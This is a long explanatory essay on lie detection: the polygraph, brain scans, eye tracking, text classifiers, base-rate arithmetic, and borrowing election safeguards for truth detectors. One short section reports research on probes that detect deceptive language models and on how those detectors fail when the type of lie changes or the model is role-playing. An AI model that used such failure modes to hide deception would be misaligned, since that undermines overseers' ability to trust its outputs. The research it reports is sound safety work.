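A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, sweating and similar responses. Lying can affect them, but so can the fear of not being believed. The National Research Council found some evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already think they are guilty.

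The meaning of a polygraph reading depends heavily on the questions asked. In *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate from the British security research center CREST, the psychologist Aldert Vrij and the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin discuss the main kinds of test. Suppose someone stole a watch from an office.

- **Concealed information test.** The examiner names six objects, including the watch. The thief should react most strongly to the watch because he recognizes it. An innocent person who knows nothing about the theft has a one in six chance of doing so by luck, and a one in 36 chance of picking out the right detail on two such questions.
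- **Comparison question test.** The examiner asks, "Did you take the watch?" and also something vaguer, such as "Have you ever taken anything that wasn't yours?" The examiner makes people think that a "yes" to the vague question would look bad, so nearly everyone lies and says "no." In theory, the thief reacts more to the question about the watch and an innocent person reacts more to the vague one.

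Vrij calls the concealed information test brilliant but says the comparison test has no solid theory behind it. An examiner who already suspects someone tends to stress the question about the crime, which makes that person more likely to fail. Grubin supports polygraph testing but says the polygraph "isn't a 'lie detector.'" He says it records responses linked to thinking and personal memory.

Newer methods have the same limitation. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* explains that some brain-wave tests use scalp electrodes to look for a response that occurs when a person recognizes something. Eye trackers, which record where people look and for how long, are often used to test for recognition too. These tests could flag an innocent witness who saw the thief take the watch, because she would also recognize the watch.

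Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a type of brain scan, tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Researchers compare scans of a person lying with scans of the same person telling the truth. Langleben and Moriarty (2012) wrote that it was unclear whether any pattern of brain activity is specific to deception, because the pattern seemed to vary with the task.

Language classifiers are programs that learn which patterns of words are more common in a collection of known lies. They use no information about the speaker beyond the text.

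### How accurate is the polygraph?

Without instruments, people detect lies correctly about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tested language models on the same task.

The National Research Council analyzed 52 sets of laboratory data on the polygraph, covering 3,099 examinations, and seven sets from real investigations. It scored each set with an accuracy index, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median was 0.86 for the laboratory sets and 0.89 for the real investigations.

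When about 10 percent of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars it caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent across studies. Concealed information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison tests, 0.88 against 0.85, but the difference could easily be chance. This gives Vrij's preference only weak support, though it doesn't affect his argument about the theory.

The review warned readers that the index is not a percentage of correct results. But Grubin told the CREST audience that the review had found accuracy of 80 to 90 percent for tests about a single incident.

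The review also concluded that laboratory and field studies both overstate the polygraph's accuracy. Laboratory volunteers lie about staged crimes and have little to lose, and researchers test them under unusually controlled conditions. In field studies, researchers have trouble finding out who lied and often rely on confessions. An examiner may press a guilty person who fails the test until he confesses, and the study then counts the result as correct. A guilty person who passes may never confess, so the study leaves out the polygraph's mistake.

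The review concluded that the polygraph is almost certainly less accurate for screening than for investigating a crime. A screening examiner who asks an employee, "Have you ever revealed classified information?" has no particular incident in mind, and the employee may not be sure what counts.

A lie detector can be useful without being accurate if it prompts people to disclose more. Britain has required polygraph tests for some sex offenders since 2014. Grubin reported that an earlier study of volunteers had found about five times as many new, relevant disclosures where probation officers used the polygraph. Vrij agreed that disclosures increase but said that the tests have no effect on reoffending and that nobody knows how many of the disclosures are true. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert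 machine they believe is one.

### Brain scans, eye trackers and text

Langleben and Moriarty reported that brain scans could distinguish lies from truth in individual people with 76 to 90 percent accuracy in controlled laboratory experiments. Another version of their paper gives 71 to over 90 percent. The experimenters had told or allowed participants to lie, so the scans may partly have detected people following instructions.

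In one experiment, scans correctly classified 25 of 36 people who had taken part in a staged theft. Those 25 then committed another staged crime, and the scans caught all of them again. But the scans cleared only five of 15 people who had committed no crime. The detection rate alone can therefore be misleading, because a test that flags nearly everyone will catch nearly every liar.

In 2010 a federal court in Tennessee considered brain scans of a man accused of Medicare fraud. The first scan indicated that he was truthful and the second that he was lying. After the examiner reworded the questions, a third indicated that he was truthful. The judge excluded the evidence and wondered whether a fourth scan would have shown deception again. The doubt was reasonable, given that *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* reports poor agreement between repeated measurements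 from this general kind of scan, with an average reliability of 0.397 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The most impressive recent accuracy figure comes from eye tracking. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026), 20 people stole examination questions in a staged crime, and 19 others knew nothing about it. All 39 then took concealed information tests with an eye tracker and a polygraph. Eye tracking classified 37 of them correctly (94.9 percent). The polygraph classified 88.2 percent correctly, excluding five people whose results the examiner found inconclusive. With those five included, it was right about 30 of the 39, or 77 percent.

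The study tested only 39 people, so eye tracking's true accuracy under the same conditions could plausibly be as low as 83 percent. The conditions were also favorable, because the innocent participants knew nothing about the crime. In a real case, innocent suspects might have read about it in the news.

The accuracy of brain-wave lie detection depends heavily on whether the program was trained on recordings of the people being tested. *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves* (Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 27 people who each lied in one session and told the truth in another. A program trained on other recordings of the same people classified short slices of a session with 99.94 percent accuracy. A program tested on people who were not in its training data classified 66.7 percent of sessions correctly, with an accuracy index of 0.58. The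 66.7 percent is probably too high, because the researchers chose the cutoff between truth and lie using the scores from those same sessions. They call the 99.94 percent an optimistic upper bound and say the technology is far from ready for use.

Algorithms can also detect some lies from text. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023), in *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. They trained a classifier on 1,536 of these statements, always testing it on ones it had not been trained on. It was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for human judges. It caught 81 percent of the lies but also labeled 47 percent of the true statements as lies.

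Most of the people tested to produce these figures were not trying hard to defeat the test. Countermeasures, which are deliberate efforts to pass, can greatly reduce accuracy. In one brain-scan experiment that Langleben and Moriarty cite, accuracy fell from 100 to 33 percent when participants used them. The National Research Council found reason to fear a similar problem with the polygraph, especially from spies, who have the motive and resources to prepare.

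*Lie Detection*, a review of the whole range of methods, concludes that detection rates remain well below the legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt."

### When most people are honest

The base rate, here the share of people tested who are lying, can matter more than the quality of the test. The table shows the results of testing 10,000 people with a hypothetical detector that catches 70 percent of liars and clears 95 percent of honest people, which is better than most of the methods above.

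| Share who are lying | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3,500 | 250 | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 700 | 450 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | about 500 | 1.4% |

The detector is the same in every row. As liars become rarer, there are fewer of them to catch, while the number of honest people it can wrongly flag grows. If *s* is the share of liars it catches, *c* the share of honest people it clears and *b* the base rate, the last column is

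*s* × *b* ÷ [*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*)].

Langleben and Moriarty took the 70 and 95 percent figures from research on a test for depression. They used them to warn that a test's results in a balanced laboratory sample are a poor guide to how it will perform in screening. (They give 63 percent for the one-in-ten case, but the formula gives 61.) They doubted that any lie detector would ever be good enough to screen large groups of mostly innocent people. They were more hopeful about criminal investigations, where a larger share of the people tested are lying.

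The National Research Council considered a polygraph screening of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports. With a threshold strict enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. With a more lenient threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the spies pass. The lenient test classifies over 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, but so would a test that passed everyone.

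A test that catches eight of the spies could wrongly flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees if half of the people it flags are to be spies. That is one two-hundredth of the number wrongly flagged in the example.

Doctors often deal with this problem by giving everyone a cheap test and following up with a more accurate one. The review found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph would probably help much less, because an employee whose nerves made her fail once is likely to be nervous again. So the review advised that if agencies screened employees with the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. It also warned that officials might relax other precautions because everyone had passed.

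In 2006 the US Department of Energy ended polygraph screening of employees without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The Pentagon, by contrast, asked for $30.3 million to build an AI lie detector for vetting staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, says the five-year program would combine AI scoring with sensors that read a person's body from a distance. In October, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) raised the possibility that the Pentagon had already dropped the idea.

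AI may well find patterns that human examiners miss, but if a frightened honest person and a liar produce the same readings, no program can use those readings to tell them apart. For this reason, the National Research Council expected only modest gains from better analysis.

### The call for clinical trials

Langleben and Moriarty proposed testing brain scans for lie detection the way regulators test new drugs. Small studies had shown the method could work on healthy volunteers, but nobody knew its error rates in realistic conditions. They wanted publicly funded trials at several research centers, with hundreds of participants, only a few of them liars. The trials would vary the stakes, include people of different ages and medical conditions, measure the effect of countermeasures and compare the scans directly with the polygraph. They estimated the cost in the millions of dollars, far less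 than a typical late-stage drug trial costs.

Until then, they wanted courts to keep excluding the scans. Courts did exclude them in the American cases that *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* reviewed. The proposal is still good, because the 2026 studies of eye tracking and brain waves, with 39 and 27 participants, are much too small to establish the error rates that a court or an employer would need.

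However, a realistic trial would be hard to run. Researchers can't ethically threaten volunteers with prison, and they often can't find out which real suspects lied.

### Detectors for language models

Researchers can study lying more directly in AI language models, because they can record a model's internal activity and create thousands of examples with known answers. A common detector, called a linear probe, learns which combinations of internal values go with deceptive text. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that simple probes can catch 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses, but harder tests give weaker results. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an accuracy index of 0.979, but it caught only 57 percent of cases when researchers limited false alarms to 2 percent, and 19 percent when they limited them to 1 percent. That probe read the internal activity of a model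 processing a record of another model's behavior, not the activity of the deceiving model itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when the type of lie changes, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures when models play a role, which a useful detector has to distinguish from lying.

### What would people do with a better one?

In a 2009 essay for the website Edge, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris imagined lie detectors hidden behind the paneling of courtrooms and boardrooms. People would pass between "zones of obligatory candor," where everyone expects a machine to check what they say, and places without such machines. Harris thought most people would miss the freedom to lie at a press conference no more than they miss the freedom to undress in a restaurant.

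Harris assumed that detectors would become very accurate and, ideally, cheap and unobtrusive. If they stayed expensive, he expected them to be available at least when the stakes were high. He accepted that they would make some errors, as juries do. That comparison is fair for a criminal trial, where a detector's result would be one piece of evidence among many, but it is weaker for a boardroom where nearly everyone is honest, because most alarms there could be false.

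He also argued that if people generally believed in the machines, they would behave differently whether or not the machines worked as well as hoped. The National Research Council's comparison with an inert machine gives this some support. But the council expected the effect to fade once people learned that a technique was unreliable, and a society that relied on belief alone would have a strong reason to suppress bad test results.

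A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong argued for making lie detectors widely available instead of leaving them to courts and governments. Its author thought groups of friends, employers and political movements could use them to find trustworthy people and keep manipulators out. The author gave a 75 percent chance that groups that successfully adopted the technology would overtake the rest of their societies, economically and politically, in under ten years.

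The proposal is based on the assumptions that a reliable detector may be only a few breakthroughs away and that nearly everyone could use one. Yet the post consists largely of a paper in which Langleben and Moriarty doubted that any detector would ever suit the screening of mostly honest people, which is often what hiring involves. A detector also can't predict behavior because, as one commenter observed, a person who later steals from a friend may honestly have intended not to.

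Other commenters feared a detector that worked. One argued that greater reliability would make a ban more necessary, because refusing a test would look like guilt and employers could check workers for loyalty. The author replied that people could agree not to ask about some subjects. That may work among friends, but an employee who needs the job has little power to insist on such an agreement.

An experiment by von Schenk and colleagues suggests that access to a lie detector, even a mediocre one, makes people readier to accuse others of lying. Participants knew that half of the statements were false. Without the classifier, 19 percent accused a writer of lying. Among those who chose to pay for its prediction and received it, 58 percent did, rising to 85 percent when it predicted a lie. In the group offered this choice, only 51 percent of all accusations were correct, which is no better than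 chance.

James Halperin's 1996 novel *The Truth Machine* imagines an infallible lie detector. Because it gives no false alarms, the base rate no longer matters. Courts adopt it first, then businesses and private individuals, and crime falls greatly. But the inventor has secretly programmed the machine to ignore his own lies when he uses a hidden trigger. Testing it on other people would never reveal this exception.

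## Which election safeguards would work for a truth detector?

In March 2008, a decade before he started VotingWorks, Ben Adida compared voting machines with lie detectors in *Trusting the Machine*, a post on his blog Benlog. He had been puzzled when an election official in a documentary broke down in tears after watching a hacked voting machine report a wrong total. He understood her reaction after seeing a television show that strapped contestants to a lie detector and asked them humiliating questions. A contestant lost everything if the device indicated a lie, however firmly she denied it, and Adida guessed that most viewers would believe the device. He wrote that people assume a machine has no emotions and therefore can't be biased or wrong about a fact, such as how many people voted for Bob, and forget that it is "just another human being behind the curtain."

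Adida was guessing about human instinct, and the evidence only partly supports him. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, few people chose to use a lie-detection algorithm, but those who did became much more willing to accuse others. So people may not seek out a machine's verdict but may still defer to it once they have it. Brian O'Neill (2026), who worked for the CIA for 27 years, warned in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* about the certainty polygraphs can appear to convey. *What lies beneath*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, suggests that automated lie detection could also make accusers less accountable. A manager who would otherwise have to give reasons for calling an employee a liar can blame the device instead.

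### What each safeguard could establish

The table compares six election safeguards. The column on truth detectors is inference, because nobody appears to have put one through all six.

| Safeguard | What it establishes for a vote count | What it could establish for a truth detector |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | Whether the program follows the counting rules | What the device measures, but not whether that reveals lying |
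| Checked copies | That machines run the approved software | That the device in use matches the one that passed its tests |
| Custody records | That nobody swapped ballots or altered machines | That nobody altered the device or its recordings |
| Rival observers | That people read the ballots correctly | That the examiner followed the agreed procedure |
| Random audit | That the reported winner really won | That the device made certain errors, where other evidence exists |
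| Voter receipts | That a voter's own vote is in the count | That a person's own readings produced her result |

Stanislav Pravytskyi and colleagues published the wiring diagram and code for a lie detector that anyone can build with a pulse sensor and an Arduino, a cheap programmable circuit board. A reader can check that the code handles the pulse signal properly, but that doesn't show whether a liar's pulse differs from a nervous honest person's. Experts can check a vote-counting program against a legal rule, such as adding one to the total of the candidate the voter marked, but there is no comparable rule for deciding from a pulse whether someone is lying.

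Publishing a lie test's method might also help liars prepare, which is a better argument for secrecy than the voting machine vendors have. Kerckhoffs could recommend publishing a cipher's method because the key stays secret, but most lie tests have no key. The concealed information test has something close to one, because it relies on details of the crime that only the culprit would know. Its method could be public as long as the police kept those details out of the news.

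Software checks and custody records would work almost as well for truth detectors as for voting machines. Officials could compare each detector's software with the tested version, seal the device and log everyone who handled it. But these steps only show that nobody has changed the device. They would not have exposed the inventor in *The Truth Machine*, because the code that exempted him was part of the original program and would appear in every exact copy.

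Officials would also have to protect the original signals recorded in each test so that another examiner could redo the scoring, much as New Jersey officials could redo the arithmetic on old breath tests.

Observers from both sides could make sure that the examiner asked the agreed questions neutrally. That would be a real improvement, since an examiner's suspicions can affect a polygraph result. But they couldn't see what the person believes, whereas observers at a hand count can see the mark on a ballot and object if somebody misreads it.

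Receipts would help least. A receipt would let the person tested take her readings home and ask her own expert to score them. She also knows whether she lied, so an honest person who fails knows that the device is wrong, just as a voter knows when a touchscreen has printed the wrong name. Neither can prove it, and a liar who fails will make the same complaint, so officials who counted complaints would learn little about false alarms. They would learn nothing about missed lies, because a liar who passes will not complain.

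### A belief leaves no ballot

The main difference between a ballot scanner and a truth detector is that people can recount ballots without the scanner. If a truth detector indicates that an employee lied about selling secrets, there is no record of her belief that people can read for themselves. Repeating the test is no more an independent check than reading a paperless voting machine's memory twice.

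Some lies leave other evidence, such as a payment in a bank account. An agency could pick 100 people at random from those who passed and investigate them thoroughly. If investigators found five liars, the agency would know that the detector had missed at least five lies. If they found none, it would have learned less, because a liar who fooled the detector may also have hidden the evidence. So this kind of audit is better at showing that a detector is bad than at showing that it is good, whereas a full hand count of well-kept ballots can show whether a voting machine's total was right or wrong.

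### Testing with known answers

The nearest substitute for a recount is a blind test, in which the testers know who is lying and the people operating the device do not. The following version combines several election safeguards:

1. An independent body secretly tells some volunteers, chosen at random, to take money from a drawer, and films what everyone does.
2. It publishes a hash of the list of takers, so that nobody can change the list later.
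3. Every volunteer denies taking the money. The manufacturer and its critics jointly run the device without knowing who took it.
4. They publish all the results, and only then does the independent body release the list.

Suppose the device makes no mistakes in 300 trials. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This is also why 299 matching ballots can confirm a 51–49 election. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of error-free trials.

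A device may be better at clearing honest people than at catching liars, so it would need 300 trials with each group. Even that is too few for screening. In the National Research Council's spy example, a detector must wrongly flag no more than 8 in 10,000 loyal employees. To show that it meets that rate, testers would need more than 3,700 honest volunteers without a single false alarm.

A perfect run is a harsh requirement, since a device with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would get through 300 trials without an error only 22 percent of the time. Testers could instead allow one error in 473 trials, which supports the same conclusion. But they have to choose the number of trials in advance, because a manufacturer that could stop whenever its record looked good would have a much better chance of getting a bad device through the test.

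Some proposals rely on accuracy figures supported by much less evidence. *Reduce AGI risks using modern lie detection technology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests giving lie detection tests to researchers who work on highly capable AI, with questions such as "Are you a spy?" It cites one company's claim that its brain scans are at least 99 percent accurate. Supporting that figure would take at least about 300 trials, even if the test made no errors.

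### Do the test liars resemble real ones?

All these calculations assume that the volunteers resemble the people the device will later judge. Election auditors don't need this assumption, because they draw their sample from the ballots that decided the race. Suppose one real liar in ten has learned to beat the detector, but none of the volunteers has. The device could pass all 300 trials in which volunteers lied and still miss 10 percent of real liars.

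In research on detecting lies from text, it is hard to study realistic lies and also know who told them. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports and found that only 36 used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 110, researchers typically told people to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. In 75, researchers inferred who had lied, sometimes from court decisions or other people's impressions. A program trained on court decisions may learn to predict what judges decide, including their mistakes.

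Known answers can also mislead when the true and false statements come from different groups of people. About a quarter of the reports used a collection that combines genuine reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones by paid online workers. A program can score well on it by telling the two groups of writers apart, even if it cannot recognize a lie. Loconte and colleagues found that programs were about 4.7 percentage points less accurate on average when tested on a different set of data. They also cite cases where accuracy fell to chance when the subject changed, for example from opinions to intentions. They suggest freezing a finished program and then testing it on newly collected statements.

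Researchers studying AI deception face a similar obstacle. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own.

For human lies, testers could make trials more like real use by hiding known cases among real ones, as in parallel testing of voting machines. If an agency screens 1,000 applicants a year, an independent body could send in 50 more with invented life stories, without telling the examiners which ones they were. But the fake applicants could lose at most a bonus, while a real spy might go to prison. No trial is likely to remove that difference, so a good result would still be weaker evidence than a hand count of ballots.

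### If rival devices agree

Opposed parties could each build their own detector and compare the results. Converus, a Utah company that sells an eye-tracking test called EyeDetect, already makes a similar argument. According to Blue Line's *A new credibility assessment method has come to town*, the company puts confidence in a result as high as 97 to 99 percent when EyeDetect and a polygraph agree.

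A simple calculation gives a similar figure, though Converus may have reached its own differently. Suppose each device is right 90 percent of the time, half of the people tested are lying, and the two devices make unrelated errors. Both will flag 81 percent of liars (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 percent of honest people (0.1 × 0.1). A person flagged by both then has a 98.8 percent chance of being a liar (0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01)).

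The result is much less impressive if the same people tend to fool both devices. The table gives the chance that a person flagged by both is lying.

| Errors of the two devices | Half are lying | 1 in 100 is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 98.8% | 45% |
| About half shared | 94% | 14% |
| Identical | 90% | 8% |

Even political rivals may build devices that make the same errors if they rely on the same theory. The Intercept (2023) reported that EyeDetect+, a newer version of the eye test, also uses traditional polygraph measurements. A former CIA officer wrote in Defense One (2025) that no physiological reaction is specific to lying. If so, a frightened honest person could fail both a polygraph built by Republicans and one built by Democrats.

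In Canberra's elections, a second counting program exposed mistakes in the first, but if a voter's ranking had been recorded wrongly, both programs would have counted the wrong ranking. Rival truth detectors would have similar limits. They would be most useful when they disagreed, because at least one would have to be wrong. They could also expose a secret exemption like the one in *The Truth Machine*, unless both manufacturers had included it.

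The rivals would also have to agree on which tests count. KSL's *Can a test detect those lyin' eyes?* reports that defense lawyers in Utah want to use EyeDetect in criminal trials, while prosecutors question its reliability. A defendant who could take the test privately might reveal only the results he passed. If a device misses 10 percent of liars and its errors are independent between attempts, a guilty person has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Courts could prevent such selective disclosure by requiring both sides to register every test beforehand, much as Georgia commits to its machine totals before an audit.

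### A barrier for private thoughts

In his essay for Edge, Sam Harris expected reliable lie detection to be much easier than accurate mind reading. A detector might still record more than the examiner needs, especially if it scans the brain. Designers could borrow the information barrier from warhead inspection. The device would process the signals in a sealed unit, report only whether the person seems to believe her statement, and erase everything else.

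Erasing the signals would also destroy the evidence another examiner would need to check the result. Elections similarly give up some evidence to keep ballots secret. One compromise would be to encrypt the recording and split the key between the person tested and a court, so that neither could open it alone. But losing either share could make the recording unreadable, as happened in the cryptographers' 2025 election.

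The barrier limits each answer to yes or no, but an examiner could still ask many questions on any subject. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), and a single answer may be enough to expose disloyalty. Former FBI employees told ProPublica that the bureau had used polygraphs to ask senior staff whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel, according to Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025). In a warhead inspection, governments can agree to ask only whether one object matches another. A truth detector would need a similarly short list of questions, fixed by law before the test.

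### Who would test whom?

People who control a truth detector will probably use it on people with less power. FedEx in Panama and Uber in Mexico used EyeDetect to screen drivers, and the credit agency Experian tested its staff in Colombia, according to Hot Air's *The race to create a perfect lie detector* (2019). Police in Northumbria, England, tried it on sex offenders. The people tested probably could not have insisted that their managers or the police take the test too.

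Senior officials sometimes have to take polygraph tests. In September 2026, CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that investigators had tested some of the highest-ranking officials in the US military. Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026) described the same investigation. But these tests were meant to find out who had given information to journalists, not whether the government had told the public the truth.

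The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* proposes using accurate detectors only on government officials, at all levels. Officials would face random tests about illegal influences on their work, and anyone who disliked the idea could stay out of government. That choice answers the privacy objection fairly well, but the proposal doesn't explain who would make powerful officials take the tests.

ProPublica reported that Patel had waived polygraph requirements for his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other senior appointees. The FBI denied that any of them had failed a test and said it followed all the rules. Bongino called the report a "complete fabrication," according to the Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams ‘nonsensical’ report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam*. ProPublica could not determine whether Bongino had taken a test, so the public could not tell whether he had passed, failed or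 never taken one.

A second case concerns Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, who wanted access to highly sensitive intelligence. In a letter to the Homeland Security secretary, three Democratic members of Congress wrote that a senior CISA official had refused his first request because Gottumukkala had no urgent need for the information (Thompson, Himes and Swalwell, 2025). Officials approved a second request on condition that he pass a polygraph, which he failed in July 2025.

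The Department of Homeland Security then put on leave staff who had arranged the test. It called the test "unsanctioned," according to TechNadu's *Acting CISA Director Reportedly Took Polygraph Following Intelligence Access Request*. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief's failed polygraph exam* (2026) reported that the department dropped its investigation of seven staff members in March 2026 and cleared them. The failed polygraph is weak evidence against Gottumukkala, but the leave and investigation would discourage anyone from testing a superior.

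Fixing the rules before anyone knows the result, as elections do, could help with a truth detector. A law could specify who takes the test, who authorizes it and what happens after a failure, and an outside body could run the test. Officials might still insist on their own device, claiming that an unfamiliar one could steal national secrets, and then tune that device to approve their answers. To guard against this, opponents could pick one of several copies at random for the test and take the others apart, as proposed for warhead detectors.

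These safeguards wouldn't help in a dictatorship, where the ruler makes the rules. Oskar Schindler saved more than 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust partly by lying to Nazi officials, who could have caught him with an accurate lie detector. Safeguards that improve a detector could even increase this danger, because a working device would make it easier for a dictator to find dissidents. An accurate vote count doesn't have this drawback, since it gives citizens a way to remove their rulers.

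### Could anyone refuse?

A Raptitude blog post (2015) predicted that nobody would invest in companies that refused to put their public statements through lie detection. The post presented this as an advantage for honest companies, but pressure from investors could make a voluntary test nearly compulsory.

Suppose 10 of 100 job applicants are dishonest and refuse to take a truth-detector test. If 60 of the 90 honest applicants take it, a quarter of the 40 people who refuse are dishonest, compared with a tenth of all applicants. Employers become warier of people who refuse, so more honest applicants take the test. Once only 10 honest applicants still refuse, half of those who refuse are dishonest. An honest applicant who refuses because she values her privacy or fears a false alarm then seems as likely to be dishonest as honest.

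The secret ballot removes this pressure because a voter can't prove how she voted, so nobody can punish her for withholding proof. By the same reasoning, the law would have to stop employers from accepting lie-test results even from volunteers. American law already partly does this. Since 1988 it has barred private employers from giving polygraph tests, with exceptions for armed guards and some employees suspected of theft, according to MIT Technology Review. Most American courts also exclude polygraph results unless both sides agree to admit them.

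If detectors became accurate, such bans might take away an innocent person's best way to clear herself. Courts could let defendants offer a test and forbid any mention of a refusal. But once jurors expected innocent people to take the test, they might still hold not having one against a defendant.

### Would partisans accept the result?

The television viewers Adida had in mind had no stake in whether the contestant had lied. People with a stake in the answer would probably be quicker to suspect that someone was secretly controlling the result. Many who rejected the 2020 election result blamed Dominion, and people who reject a detector's result could similarly blame its manufacturer.

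Suppose the programmer of a voting machine denies that she rigged it, and a truth detector indicates that she believes her denial. Supporters of the losing candidate might claim that the detector's manufacturer favors the winner. Blind tests run jointly with those critics would be a reasonable answer, although Georgia's hand count in 2020 shows that some people would reject it. The critics might also claim that somebody else rigged the machine without telling the programmer. Answering that claim would require a hand count of the paper ballots.
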